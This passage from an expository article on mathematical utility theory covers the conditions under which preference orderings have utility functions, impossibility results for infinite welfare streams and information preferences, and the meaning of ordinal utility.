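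This procedure leaves gaps between the numbers only at jumps, where the worse group has a best member and the better group has a worst member. Suppose a gap separates the numbers of a worse group and a better group, and the worse group has no best member. At some stage, the procedure will have placed one option from each group very close to the edges of the gap. Since the worse group has no best member, options between the two groups' innermost placed members are still to come. The next of these would land halfway between those members, inside the supposed gap, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning applies if the better group has no worst member. Ouwehand then extends the function from the countable set to all the numbers. The earlier formula, with weights 2⁻ⁿ and half weights for ties, leaves a gap of at least ¼ above the first option on the list, even if better options come arbitrarily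 close to that option.

In *Open gaps, metrization and utility*, Herden and Mehta (1996) showed that the lemma and the theorem on continuous utility functions can each be used to prove the other.

### Half of continuity

Economists often need to know only that an agent has a best option, and half of continuity is enough for that. Preferences are *upper semicontinuous* if, for every y, the options strictly worse than y form an open set. A small enough change to an option worse than y then leaves it worse than y, though a small change may make an option abruptly worse.

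Suppose a cook needs one litre of wine for a recipe, has no use for less or for any extra, and values being able to make the recipe as much as one loaf of bread. The cook's utility is the number of loaves, plus 1 if there is at least a litre of wine. Losing a drop from exactly one litre is as bad for the cook as losing a loaf, so the preferences are not continuous, but they are upper semicontinuous.

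Voorneveld and Weibull show why this guarantees a best option in any closed and bounded set of bundles. If there were none, every bundle in the set would be worse than some other bundle y in it. The open sets "worse than y" would then cover the set, and because the set is closed and bounded, finitely many of them would be enough. But the best of those finitely many y's is not worse than any of the others, so none of those finitely many sets contains it.

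Trout Rader proved in 1963 that an upper semicontinuous ordering on a second countable set of options has an upper semicontinuous utility function. De Pascale and Pegon (2026), in *The quasi-convex Rockafellar theorem*, divide the proof into two steps, which they give for the mirror-image case. The first step finds some utility function by listing the open sets in a countable base, giving the nth set the weight 2⁻ⁿ, and letting u(x) be the total weight of the sets that contain only options worse than x. If x ≻ y, then y belongs to the set of options worse than x. That set is open, so some set in the base contains y and lies within it. This base set counts towards u(x) but not towards u(y), since y is not worse than itself. Every set that counts towards u(y) also counts towards u(x), so u(x) > u(y).

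Making the function semicontinuous is harder and usually relies on the gap lemma. Bosi, Daris and Sbaiz write in *New characterizations of completely useful topologies in mathematical utility theory* (2024) that Rader's proof repeated Debreu's mistake, which Ghanshyam Mehta pointed out in 1997. Correct proofs now exist.

Voorneveld and Weibull use a different formula that needs no separate repair. They assign each member d of D the total weight of the members of D that are no better than d. The utility of x is the greatest lower bound of these totals over every d that is at least as good as x, or 1 if there is no such d. This function represents the preferences whenever any function does, and it is upper semicontinuous whenever the preferences are.

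### An ordering that is too long

Some orderings that lack a utility function look nothing like the wine drinker's preferences. One example is built from the *ordinals*, which are positions that begin with the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, and so on, and continue after all of them with ω, ω + 1, ω + 2, and so on. Every ordinal has a next one, and for any countable collection of ordinals, some ordinal comes after all of them. The ordinals that have only countably many ordinals before them, in their natural order, form the *first uncountable ordinal*, written ω₁.

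There are uncountably many of these positions. If there were only countably many, the next position after all of them would also have countably many positions before it. It would then belong to the collection and also come after every member of it, which is impossible.

Suppose an agent strictly prefers each later position to every earlier one. Each position and the next form a jump, and there are uncountably many jumps, so the agent has no utility function. But there are only countably many positions up to any given point, so a utility function can represent the agent's preferences among those.

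If we fill in the jumps by inserting a copy of the numbers between 0 and 1 between each position and the next, we get the *long line*. It still has no utility function, because the utilities of each position and the next would bound a separate interval. Yet any stretch from its beginning to a later point has the same order as an ordinary interval of numbers.

The long line also differs from the wine drinker's ranking, in which bundles of 1, 2, 3, … litres eventually surpass any given bundle. No countable set of positions does this on the long line. Each position in such a set has countably many positions before it, and countably many countable sets together make a countable set, so some position lies beyond them all. An ordering is *countably bounded* if some countable set contains, for every option, a member at least as good and a member at least as bad. Every ordering with a utility function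 is countably bounded, because we can pick countably many options whose utilities approach the function's upper and lower limits.

### Continuous preferences without a utility function

A *metric space*, a set with a measure of distance, is separable exactly when it is second countable, so by Debreu's theorem every continuous ordering on a separable metric space has a utility function. Arias de Reyna, Estevez Toranzo and Herves Beloso (1993), in *On Non Representable Preferences*, proved the converse, that every non-separable metric space has a continuous preference ordering with no utility function. The journal version is Hervés-Beloso and Estévez Toranzo (1995), *On the existence of continuous preference orderings without utility representations*.

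Non-separable spaces arise in economics when a plan has infinitely many parts. Consider plans that specify consumption for every day of an endless future, where each plan has some upper limit on its daily amounts. Let the distance between two plans be the least upper bound of their daily differences. By Cantor's argument, there are uncountably many plans of only 0s and 1s, and any two of them are at distance 1. The open balls of radius ½ around these plans do not overlap, so a countable set cannot have a member in each of them, and the space is not separable. Campión, Candeal and Induráin (2009), in *Semicontinuous Planar Total Preorders on Non-Separable Metric Spaces*, mention a space of this general kind that economists use to study allocating resources over time or across uncertain states of nature.

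The proof of the converse works as follows.

1. Any non-separable metric space contains uncountably many points that are all at least some fixed distance 3ε apart. Choose a different one of these points for each position α in ω₁.
2. Draw a ball of radius ε around each chosen point. The balls do not overlap.
3. Give every option outside the balls the lowest rank, position 0 on the long line. Inside the ball for α, let the rank rise continuously from 0 at the edge to α at the centre. This is possible because the stretch of the long line from 0 to α has the same order as an ordinary interval.
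4. A small change in an option makes only a small change in its position on the long line, so the ordering is continuous. The centres of the balls, however, have the same order as ω₁, so there is no utility function.

The ordering in this proof would be strange for a person to have. It treats every option outside the balls as equally bad, and it has uncountably many peaks, with no countable set of options that contains, for every peak, an option ranked at least as high. A theorem by Paulo Monteiro, which Arias de Reyna and colleagues discuss, explains why more ordinary preferences avoid this problem. If the set of options is *path connected*, meaning that one can move continuously between any two options without leaving the set, then a continuous ordering has a utility function exactly when it is countably bounded.

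This applies to the endless consumption plans with non-negative amounts. If a person never ranks a plan lower for offering more on some days, their preferences are countably bounded, because every plan is ranked no higher than some constant plan offering 1, 2, 3, … every day, and no lower than the plan of consuming nothing. If those preferences are also continuous, they have a utility function, even though the space is non-separable. A continuous ordering on any path-connected set also has a utility function if the set contains a best and a worst option.

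The same obstacle appears when economists start from recorded purchases instead of preferences. De Pascale and Pegon consider a possibly infinite data set of bundles and the prices at which a buyer chose them. They look for a utility function that ranks each chosen bundle strictly above every bundle that was strictly cheaper at the time. No such function can exist if the purchases form a cycle in which each chosen bundle cost more, at the prices of the time, than the next one. They prove that, in a separable Banach space (a complete vector space with a notion of length), a function exists whenever there is no such cycle. The result can fail without separability. In a non-separable space, they construct a consistent assignment of prices to bundles for which any utility function would produce uncountably many non-overlapping intervals of real numbers, which is impossible, so none exists.

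### The 2002 classification

The lexicographic and long orderings are two kinds of ordering that have no utility function. Beardon, Candeal, Herden and colleagues (2002) gave a complete list in *The non-existence of a utility function*. Their theorem concerns *chains*, which are orderings without ties, but it extends to all preference orderings if we treat tied options as one. A chain has no utility function if and only if it is long, planar, Aronszajn-like or Souslin.

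A *long* chain contains either a copy of ω₁ or a reversed copy, in which the agent always prefers earlier positions to later ones. The rest of the ordering may be ordinary.

A *planar* chain contains a copy of some part of the lexicographic plane that has no utility function of its own, such as the bundles with one loaf or none. Two numbers can describe any bundle's place in the lexicographic plane, with the second used only to break ties in the first. But Giarlotta notes that no countable list of numerical criteria, taken in order of priority, can represent a long chain.

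*Aronszajn* chains are uncountable but not long, and only their countable parts have utility functions. The wine drinker's ranking is different, because the bundles without bread are uncountable and the number of litres of wine is a utility function for them. Set theorists can prove that Aronszajn chains exist, but the constructions don't obviously describe anyone's tastes.

In a *Souslin* chain, every collection of non-overlapping, non-empty intervals is countable, but no countable set has a member in every non-empty interval. Such a chain has no utility function, but the usual way of proving this, by finding uncountably many non-overlapping intervals, can fail. The standard axioms of set theory do not settle whether Souslin chains exist.

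Later statements of the theorem, by Giarlotta and by Campión and colleagues, list only the long, planar and Aronszajn types. The two lists are compatible because a Souslin chain has no utility function and is not long, so by the shorter list it must contain a planar or an Aronszajn pattern. The shorter list therefore holds whether or not Souslin chains exist.

Continuity excludes some of these types. Campión and colleagues use Monteiro's theorem to show that no continuous ordering on a path-connected metric space is planar, since planar orderings are countably bounded. Aronszajn chains are also countably bounded, because a chain that is not must contain a copy of ω₁ or its reverse, and Aronszajn chains contain neither. Continuous preferences on a path-connected set therefore lack a utility function only if they are too long. Semicontinuity does not exclude planar orderings. Campión and colleagues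 construct a semicontinuous one on every connected metric space that is not separable.

### Useful topologies

More recent research concerns topologies on which every continuous ordering has a continuous utility function. Gerhard Herden named such topologies *useful* in 1991. *Useful topologies and separable systems* (Herden and Pallack, 2000) generalised the theorems of Eilenberg and Debreu and the result on non-separable metric spaces.

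A metric space is useful exactly when it is separable. In general, separability is neither sufficient nor necessary for usefulness. It is not sufficient because of the drinker who can have one loaf or none. If the open sets are the unions of open intervals in the drinker's ranking, the preferences are continuous and the bundles with rational amounts of wine make the topology separable, but there is no utility function. Separability is not necessary because, on some path-connected spaces that are not separable, every continuous ordering has a best and a worst option and therefore a utility function.

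Bosi and colleagues study *completely useful* topologies, on which every upper semicontinuous ordering has an upper semicontinuous utility function. Every second countable topology is completely useful by Rader's theorem, and so are some others. Bosi and colleagues prove that a topology is completely useful exactly when it is *short*, *thin* and *locally thin*. These conditions restrict nested families of open sets, where one of any two sets contains the other. An upper semicontinuous ordering produces such a family, because the set of options worse than x grows as x gets better.

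Shortness, thinness and local thinness correspond to the long, planar and Aronszajn types of ordering, respectively. A short topology has no such family ordered like an uncountable ordinal or its reverse. Thinness limits the families that behave like the ranking of wine with one loaf or none, which has uncountably many jumps. Local thinness excludes certain families ordered like an Aronszajn chain.

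The theorem also gives an equivalent condition, *strong separability*, that closely resembles order separability. For every such family of open sets, there must be a countable set of options that contains, for any two sets in the family with a third strictly between them, an option that belongs to the larger set but not to the smaller.

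## Ethical and informational principles that rule out a utility function

Some principles that many people find reasonable rule out a utility function, just as the wine drinker's unusual refusal to trade wine for bread does. They include two about fairness between generations and one about the value of information.

### Endless streams of welfare

Suppose a planner ranks policies by how well off they leave each generation, and there is no last generation. Each policy yields a *stream* x = (x₁, x₂, x₃, …), where xₙ is the welfare of generation n. The planner has a preference ordering over streams. A utility function for it, which economists call a *social welfare function*, would sum up each stream in one number. The planner accepts two principles:

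- The *Pareto principle*: if x is better than y for at least one generation and worse for none, then x ≻ y.
- *Finite anonymity*: if swapping the welfare levels of finitely many generations turns x into y, then x ~ y.

Utilitarians have long held the second principle. Zame's *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (2007) quotes Henry Sidgwick's view that when someone lives cannot affect the value of their happiness. The mathematician Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that valuing later enjoyments less than earlier ones is "ethically indefensible".

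With only finitely many generations, total welfare would be a utility function that satisfies both principles. But in an endless future, totals are often infinite. The streams (1, 1, 1, …) and (2, 1, 1, …) have the same infinite total, although the second is better by the Pareto principle.

### Basu and Mitra's proof

The economists Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that an ordering that satisfies both principles has no utility function, even if each generation's welfare can only be 0 or 1. The proof builds two streams for every real number r between 0 and 1.

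1. List the rational numbers between 0 and 1 as q₁, q₂, q₃, …. Let x(r) be the stream that gives generation n welfare 1 if qₙ < r, and 0 otherwise.
2. Let y(r) be the same stream, except that the first generation with welfare 0 now gets 1. By the Pareto principle, y(r) ≻ x(r), so a utility function would give the two streams different numbers, which bound an interval.
3. Take a larger number s. Every generation that has welfare 1 in x(r) also has it in x(s), and so do the infinitely many generations whose rationals are at least r but less than s.
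4. The stream y(r) has only one more 1 than x(r). If x(s) has a 0 in that place, swap the extra 1 in y(r) with the 0 of one of the generations from step 3. By finite anonymity, the new stream is exactly as good as y(r). Now x(s) has a 1 wherever this stream does, and infinitely many more, so x(s) ≻ y(r).
5. The interval for s therefore lies entirely above the interval for r. There would be one interval for each real number between 0 and 1, and none would overlap, which is impossible.

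For example, let the list begin 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5, 2/5. Then x(0.4) begins (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0), y(0.4) begins (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0), and x(0.45) begins (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1). Swapping the first and seventh generations in y(0.4) makes its first seven entries match those of x(0.45). Further along, x(0.45) has a 1 for every rational strictly between 0.4 and 0.45, where the swapped stream has a 0.

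The single extra generation plays the same role as the loaf of bread did for the wine drinker, but this planner gives no good or generation priority over the others.

If welfare can take any value from 0 to 1, the result also implies that the planner's preferences are not continuous when distance is measured as it was for the endless consumption plans. If they were continuous, they would have a utility function by Monteiro's theorem. Peter Diamond had already proved in 1965 that the two principles conflict with this kind of continuity.

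### How many generations must gain

The proof relies on the planner counting a gain to a single generation as an improvement. Crespo, Nuñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2009), in *On the impossibility of representing infinite utility streams*, showed that the impossibility remains even if the planner may ignore gains to finitely many generations. According to *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (2020), two possible welfare levels are enough for this result too.

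Several later papers weaken the Pareto principle further and examine which sets of welfare levels then permit a utility function. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (Dubey and Laguzzi, 2026) collects these results and adds the case in which all but finitely many generations gain. The table assumes finite anonymity, at least two welfare levels, and no loss for any generation.

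| The planner must prefer the new stream if | Some such ordering has a utility function |
|---|---|
| at least one generation gains | never |
| infinitely many generations gain | never |
| the share of gainers among the first n generations keeps returning above some fixed positive level | never |
| that share eventually stays above some fixed positive level | if there are finitely many welfare levels |
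| that share approaches 100% as n grows | if there are finitely many welfare levels |
| all but finitely many generations gain | if no set of welfare levels is ordered like the integers |
| every generation gains | if no set of welfare levels is ordered like the integers |

The numbers between 0 and 1 contain a set ordered like the integers, with neither a first nor a last member, such as …, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, …. So if welfare can be any number from 0 to 1, there is no utility function, even if the only changes the planner has to count as better are those that improve everyone's welfare.

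If welfare levels can only be 1, 2, 3, …, the welfare of the worst-off generation is a utility function that meets this weakest requirement, because the lowest level rises when everyone gains. This function fails if welfare can be any number from 0 to 1, because the stream (1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …) has no lowest level. Using the greatest lower bound instead also fails, because it is 0 both for this stream and for the stream of zeros, though every generation is better off in the first.

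Dubey and Laguzzi's function for the levels 1, 2, 3, … is more sensitive. It ranks a stream higher if fewer generations are at level 1, breaks ties by the number at level 2, and so on, stopping at the first level that infinitely many generations have in both streams. This ordering is lexicographic, with infinitely many criteria, but it has a utility function because each criterion is a whole number or infinity. Finite lists of whole numbers, each followed by infinities, form a countable set that separates any two streams ranked differently. If two streams start with the same welfare level, deleting it from both leaves their ranking unchanged, so a planner has no reason to revise the ranking merely because a generation has passed.

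### Principles that favour equality

Finite anonymity forbids favouring one generation because of its date, but other principles are needed to favour equal streams over unequal ones. Under the *Pigou–Dalton principle*, a transfer of welfare from a better-off generation to a worse-off one is an improvement if nothing is lost and the two do not change places. Under *strong equity*, the transfer is an improvement even if the better-off generation loses more than the other gains, again provided they do not change places.

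Alcantud, in *The impossibility of social evaluations of infinite streams with strict inequality aversion*, finds that such principles conflict with a social welfare function almost everywhere. But Dubey and Laguzzi (2021), in *Equitable preference relations on infinite utility streams*, cite an exception, a function that satisfies Pigou–Dalton, anonymity and a limited efficiency condition when welfare ranges from 0 to 1.

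They then extend strong equity to cover transfers between infinitely many pairs of generations at once. A utility function can satisfy this extended principle only if there are at most seven welfare levels. The limit falls to five if the function must also never rank a stream lower for offering more. With finite anonymity, no utility function exists once there are four levels. Four is also the smallest number at which the extended principle applies, since the richer and poorer generations each need a level before and after the transfer.

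### Orderings that exist but that nobody can describe

Basu and Mitra's theorem leaves open whether any ordering satisfies the Pareto principle and finite anonymity, but Lars-Gunnar Svensson had already proved in 1980 that some do. He started from an incomplete ranking, in which x is better than y if rearranging finitely many generations in x can make it better than y for someone and worse for no one. This ranking follows directly from the two principles, but it does not rank (1, 0, 1, 0, …) against (0, 1, 0, 1, …), because after any such rearrangement each stream is still better than the other for infinitely many generations.

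Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that such a ranking can always be extended to a complete and transitive one without reversing any strict preference. If there were only countably many streams, one could go through the undecided pairs in order, settling each one and drawing the consequences. There are uncountably many, so the result relies on the *axiom of choice*, which guarantees that for any collection of non-empty sets there is a function that picks one member from each, but doesn't provide a rule for picking.

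Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, describes another way to obtain a complete ordering. Suppose we could classify every set of whole numbers as large or small, so that

- a set that omits only finitely many numbers is large;
- any set that contains a large set is large;
- the overlap of two large sets is large; and
- for every set, either it or its complement is large, but not both.

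Mathematicians call the collection of large sets a *free ultrafilter*. The planner can rank x at least as high as y when, for a large set of n, the first n generations have at least as much total welfare in x as in y. The total for (1, 0, 1, 0, …) exceeds the total for (0, 1, 0, 1, …) by 1 at every odd n and equals it at every even n. The first stream is therefore better if the set of odd numbers is large, and the two tie if the set of even numbers is large. Neither ethical principle helps decide which sets should be large. Proving that a free ultrafilter exists also requires the axiom of choice or something like it.

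Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel conjectured in 2003 that every such ordering would have this defect. Zame and Lauwers confirmed it in different ways. Zame's argument uses probability, and is simplest when a fair coin decides whether each generation's welfare is 0 or 1. Suppose two streams x and y are drawn this way and the event x ≻ y has a probability.

1. Swapping finitely many generations in either stream never affects whether x ≻ y. By a theorem of Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage, the event must then have probability 0 or 1.
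2. By symmetry, y ≻ x has the same probability. The two events exclude each other, so both have probability 0, and the two streams tie with probability 1.
3. There is therefore some fixed stream with which a random stream ties with probability 1. If we reverse the first generation's welfare in a random stream, the result is another random stream, which also ties with the fixed one with probability 1.
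4. So some stream ties with its own reversal. But one of these two is better for the first generation and the same for everyone else, which contradicts the Pareto principle.

The set of pairs for which x ≻ y holds is therefore *non-measurable*, meaning that the event x ≻ y has no probability. Robert Solovay showed in 1970 that one cannot prove the existence of non-measurable sets of real numbers without a strong form of the axiom of choice. The weaker form, which permits endless sequences of choices and suffices for nearly all of economics, is not enough. His result assumes that the existence of a certain very large infinite number is consistent with the usual axioms. Zame concludes that proving the planner's ordering exists also requires the strong form. He also proves that, although a formula might define such an ordering, no one can prove from the standard axioms, even with the axiom of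 choice, that the ordering it defines satisfies both principles.

Zame also claimed, mistakenly, that any such ordering must treat almost all pairs of streams as ties. A correction by Greinecker and Nielsen, also titled *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, gives a counterexample. They extend Svensson's incomplete ranking so that two streams tie only if one is a finite rearrangement of the other, so almost all pairs are strictly ranked. Zame's step from probability 0 for each event to probability 1 for a tie is valid only if the events have probabilities. His main theorems still hold because their proofs assume this for the sake of contradiction.

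Lauwers needs only that the planner notices gains to infinitely many generations. He takes an infinite set of generations n₁ < n₂ < n₃ < … and compares two streams. The first gives welfare 1 to the generations from n₁ up to but not including n₂, from n₃ up to n₄, and so on, and the second gives welfare 1 to the blocks of generations in between. The set is *late* if the second stream is better. Removing n₁ from a late set swaps the two streams, except that the first block of generations no longer gets welfare 1 in either, so the smaller set is not late. With similar deletions, Lauwers shows that every set that is not late contains an infinite late set.

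The late sets thus violate an infinite version of a theorem Ramsey published in 1928. Ramsey's theorem implies that if one sorts all pairs of whole numbers into two classes, some infinite set of numbers has all its pairs in one class. This pattern can fail when one sorts infinite sets instead of pairs, but proving that it does requires a strong form of the axiom of choice, as with non-measurable sets. Lauwers notes the tension between this result and Ramsey's rejection of discounting in the same year.

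An ordering can lack a utility function and still be easy to describe, as the wine drinker's preferences are in one line. For some principles about generations, though, orderings that lack a utility function are also hard to describe. *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020) considers improvements in which the share of generations that gain approaches 100% as more generations are counted. Either a social welfare function with an explicit formula satisfies the principles, or every ordering that satisfies them is non-constructive.

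### Always preferring more information

The second case concerns an agent who does not know which of many possible states of the world is true. A source of information divides the states into cells, forming a *partition*, and tells the agent which cell contains the true state. One partition is *finer* than another if it splits at least one of the other's cells and merges none. Dubra and Echenique (2001), in *Monotone Preferences over Information*, proved that if there are uncountably many states, an agent who always strictly prefers finer partitions has no utility function.

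Let the states be the temperatures from 0 to 1 on some scale. For each t strictly between 0 and 1, consider two thermometers. Thermometer Pₜ shows the exact temperature if it is below t and otherwise shows only "high". Thermometer Qₜ is the same, except that it also shows the exact temperature at t.

The partition for Qₜ is finer than the one for Pₜ because it separates t from the higher temperatures. So Qₜ ≻ Pₜ, and their utilities would bound an interval. If s is greater than t, thermometer Pₛ identifies every temperature that Qₜ does, and also those between t and s, so Pₛ ≻ Qₜ. The interval for s would therefore lie above the interval for t, and there would again be uncountably many non-overlapping intervals.

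This argument does not work if the states are countable. There are countably many pairs of states, so one can list them and give the nth pair the weight 2⁻ⁿ. The utility of a partition can then be defined as the total weight of the pairs it separates. A finer partition separates every pair that the coarser one does, and at least one more, so it has a higher utility.

With finitely many states, the number of cells in a partition is a utility function that ranks finer partitions higher. It also gives the best complete approximation to the preferences of an agent who can compare two partitions only if one is finer. Nishimura and Ok (2023) prove in *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* that, of all complete orderings, the ordering by number of cells leads to choices that differ least from this agent's over all possible menus.

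The assumption of *strict* preference is demanding when there are uncountably many states. An agent who values information only because it improves decisions gains nothing on average from having Qₜ instead of Pₜ if the temperature has probability 0 of being exactly t. Only countably many temperatures can have positive probability, because the probabilities cannot total more than 1. Such an agent is therefore indifferent between the two thermometers for all but countably many t, and for those t the intervals shrink to points. Dubra and Echenique's theorem applies to someone who values information for its own sake, including distinctions that will almost certainly never matter.

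### What to give up

A planner could likewise stop insisting that every gain counts. The drawback is more serious here, because the neglected gains go to real generations. Dubey and Laguzzi's function for the levels 1, 2, 3, … assigns the same value to (1, 1, 1, 1, …) and (1, 9, 1, 9, …), since infinitely many generations are at level 1 in both. For every social welfare function that satisfies finite anonymity, there must be some improvement for infinitely many generations that does not raise the function's value.

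Economists more often give up anonymity. If welfare levels are bounded, they can choose a number δ between 0 and 1 and let

u(x) = x₁ + δx₂ + δ²x₃ + ….

This sum is finite and satisfies the Pareto principle, but it gives (1, 0, 0, …) a utility of 1 and (0, 1, 0, …) a utility of δ. If each period is a year and δ is 0.97, welfare a century from now counts for about 5% of the same welfare today. Ramsey's complaint applies to a planner who discounts other people's welfare. It has less force against a person who discounts their own later payoffs. Zame notes that the theorems also apply to individuals, since a perfectly patient person with an endless series of payoffs would have to satisfy both principles.

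By Svensson's theorem, a planner can in theory keep both principles by using an ordering that no utility function represents. But the planner needs to know how that ordering ranks the available policies, and the existence proof does not determine the ranking in cases such as the two alternating streams.

The remaining option is to give up completeness. The *overtaking criterion* ranks x above y if, from some generation onwards, the running total of welfare in x exceeds that in y by at least some fixed positive amount. It satisfies both principles, anyone can state it, and it ranks (2, 1, 1, …) above (1, 1, 1, …). It does not rank (1, 0, 1, 0, …) against (0, 1, 0, 1, …), because the first stream's lead keeps returning to 0. If Hausman is right that reason does not require people to be able to compare everything, the planner is not at fault for leaving these two unranked. No single utility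 function can represent an incomplete ranking, but Estevan, Maura and Valero (2024) point out in *Intergenerational Preferences and Continuity* that a set of functions always can.

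## Ordinal utility and its many equivalent functions

An ordering that has a utility function has infinitely many, because the numbers only have to come in the right order. If someone prefers coffee to tea and tea to water, for example, the three drinks can have the utilities 3, 2 and 1 or 50, 7 and 0.

A theorem describes all the alternatives. If u represents an ordering, then v represents the same ordering exactly when

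v = f(u) for some f that is strictly increasing on the values u takes.

A function f is strictly increasing if a larger input always gives a larger output. For the three drinks, f turns 3 into 50, 2 into 7 and 1 into 0.

If f is strictly increasing, then v(A) ≥ v(B) exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B), which holds exactly when A ≽ B, so v represents the ordering. Conversely, suppose that u and v both represent the ordering. For each option A, let f(u(A)) = v(A). This defines f consistently, because if u(A) = u(B), then A ~ B, so v(A) = v(B). The function f is strictly increasing, because if u(A) > u(B), then A ≻ B, so v(A) > v(B).

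Economists call utility *ordinal* when only the order of the numbers carries information about preferences.

### Gaps in the values of u

The words "on the values u takes" matter when u skips some numbers. Economics Stack Exchange's *Debreu's ordinal representation theorem is unique up to a positive monotonic transformation* contains an example that fits a wine shop selling any amount up to one litre, or any amount above two litres and up to three. Let u(x) = x for every amount, and let v(x) = x for the small amounts and x − 1 for the large ones. Both functions represent a preference for more wine, but no strictly increasing function on all the real numbers turns u into v. Such a function would have to map 1.5 to a number greater than v(1) = 1 but less than v(x) for every x above 2. No such number exists, because those values of v(x) come arbitrarily close to 1.

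The same shop shows that f can be discontinuous even when u and v are both continuous. Both are continuous here because there is a gap between the small amounts and the large ones. But the transformation that turns v back into u jumps at 1, because it leaves values up to 1 unchanged and adds 1 to all the others.

This cannot happen if the set of options is connected, like the set of all bundles of wine and bread. Wakker (1991) proves in *Continuity of Transformations* that on a connected set the transformation between two continuous utility functions is continuous. The values of each function fill an interval, so an increasing transformation that jumped would leave a hole in the second interval. Wakker found that many textbooks on mathematical economics are not explicit about this.

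### What survives and what does not

All functions that represent the same ordering rank the same options highest on any menu. They also have the same *indifference curves*, the sets of bundles that the agent finds equally good, though they may assign different numbers to each curve.

The slope of an indifference curve is therefore unchanged too. Economists call it the *marginal rate of substitution*, the rate at which the agent would give up bread for a little more wine while remaining indifferent. It equals the marginal utility of wine divided by the marginal utility of bread, where the *marginal utility* of a good is the rate at which utility rises with the amount of that good. A smooth transformation f multiplies both marginal utilities by the same number, the slope of f at that point, so their ratio stays the same as long as that slope is positive.

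*Variational Analysis of Preference Relations and Their Utility Representations* (Rockafellar, 2022) shows that the rate exists even when no differentiable utility function represents the preferences, provided the indifference curves have no kinks and a few standard conditions hold. The rate comes from the geometry of the curves.

Marginal utility can differ between functions that represent the same preferences. If a person's utility is xy for x litres of wine and y loaves of bread, both positive, then log x + log y and x²y² represent the same preferences, because the first is the logarithm of xy and the second is its square.

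| | xy | log x + log y | x²y² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of 1, 2 and 3 litres with two loaves | 2, 4, 6 | 0.69, 1.39, 1.79 | 4, 16, 36 |
| Marginal utility of wine | y | 1/x | 2xy² |
| As wine increases, its marginal utility | stays the same | falls | rises |
| Marginal rate of substitution | y/x | y/x | y/x |

Each further litre of wine adds as much utility as the last under the first function, less under the second and more under the third. But the person makes the same choices under all three. With £12 to spend, wine at £3 a litre and bread at £2 a loaf, the best bundle is always two litres and three loaves.

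Even if a person's marginal utility of wine never falls, they don't spend the whole £12 on wine, because their marginal rate of substitution falls. At two litres of wine and six loaves of bread, they would give up bread at a rate of three loaves per litre. At four litres and three loaves, which they like exactly as much, the rate is only three-quarters of a loaf per litre. This is why Hicks and Allen replaced the old principle of diminishing marginal utility with one about marginal rates of substitution.

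Whether more bread raises the marginal utility of wine also depends on which equivalent utility function is used, so it is not a reliable test of whether the two goods are complements. If x is wine and y is bread, more bread raises the marginal utility of wine under xy and has no effect on it under log x + log y. Under −1/(xy), which also represents these preferences, the marginal utility of wine is 1/(x²y), so more bread lowers it.

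*Concavity* also depends on which representation is chosen. A function is concave if its value at the average of two bundles is always at least the average of its values at the two. The function xy is not concave, because its values at (1, 1) and (3, 3) are 1 and 9, which average 5, but its value at the bundle halfway between them, (2, 2), is only 4. The function log x + log y, which represents the same preferences, is concave. The preferences themselves have a weaker property, which every representation therefore shares: the average of two bundles is never worse than the worse of the two.

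### Differences and averages

*Ordinal utility differences* (Baccelli 2023) shows that a preference ordering determines how some differences in utility compare, so economists go slightly too far when they state, as they often do, that ordinal utility carries no information about differences. If A ≻ B ≻ C, then u(A) − u(C) is greater than u(A) − u(B) for every function u that represents the ordering, because the first difference contains the second. The ordering does not determine how u(A) − u(B) compares with u(B) − u(C), or how two partly overlapping differences compare.

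Four options a, b, c and d can be ranked in 24 ways without ties. By Baccelli's count, the ranking alone settles whether u(a) − u(b) exceeds u(c) − u(d) in 16 of them. In 12 of those, it does so only because one difference is positive and the other negative. In the other four, one pair of options ranks between the two options of the other pair, so its difference must be smaller in size. Baccelli credits David Mayston with seeing in 1974 that this information could matter for collective decisions. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem rules out using it, because the theorem assumes that society's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

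The comparisons that the ordering leaves open are the ones needed for choices under risk. Elster gives an example with two even gambles. Gamble A yields outcomes with utilities 3 or 4, and gamble B yields outcomes with utilities 1 or 5. The average is 3.5 for A and 3 for B, so A looks better. Squaring all four utilities keeps the outcomes in the same order, but the averages become

A: (9 + 16)/2 = 12.5

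B: (1 + 25)/2 = 13,

and now B looks better. Under ordinal utility neither set of numbers has a better claim than the other, so the instruction to choose the gamble with the higher average utility has no definite content.

Baccelli's distinction explains why the ranking reverses. A has the higher average exactly when its worse outcome exceeds B's worse outcome by more than B's better outcome exceeds A's. These differences are 2 and 1 with the original numbers, and 8 and 9 after squaring. Neither utility interval contains the other, so the ordering of the outcomes does not determine which difference is larger. If A's outcomes had utilities 3 and 5 and B's had 1 and 4, A would have the higher average after every strictly increasing transformation, because both its worse and better outcomes would exceed B's corresponding outcomes.

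### A test for meaningful statements

Measurement theorists call a statement about numbers on a scale *meaningful* only if no permitted rescaling changes whether it is true.

Elster illustrates this with temperature. Suppose it is 20°C in Paris and 10°C in New York, which is 68°F and 50°F. "It is warmer in Paris" is true on both scales. "It is twice as hot in Paris" is true only in Celsius, so its truth depends on the scale. The truth of "The difference between Paris and New York is greater than the difference between Paris and Oslo" does not, because converting to Fahrenheit multiplies every difference by 1.8. For lengths, one may change only the unit, so even the truth of "twice as long" does not depend on the scale.

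Ordinal utility permits every strictly increasing transformation, which leaves far fewer meaningful statements. It is meaningful to say that coffee has a higher utility than tea, but not that it has twice the utility. Dean, in *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization*, concludes from a similar example with snacks that there is no point in designing an experiment to check such a statement. Whatever consistent choices the experiment recorded, some utility function that represents them would make the statement true and another would make it false. The statement that the marginal utility of wine is falling is meaningless for the same reason.

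Whether a statement passes the test can depend on its wording. "This person's utility function is concave" fails, but "some concave function represents this person's preferences" passes, because it concerns the whole family of functions and is true or false of the ordering. Mandler (2006), in *Cardinality versus Ordinality*, places the assumption that utility is concave between the ordinal level of measurement and the *cardinal* level, at which comparisons of differences are also meaningful.

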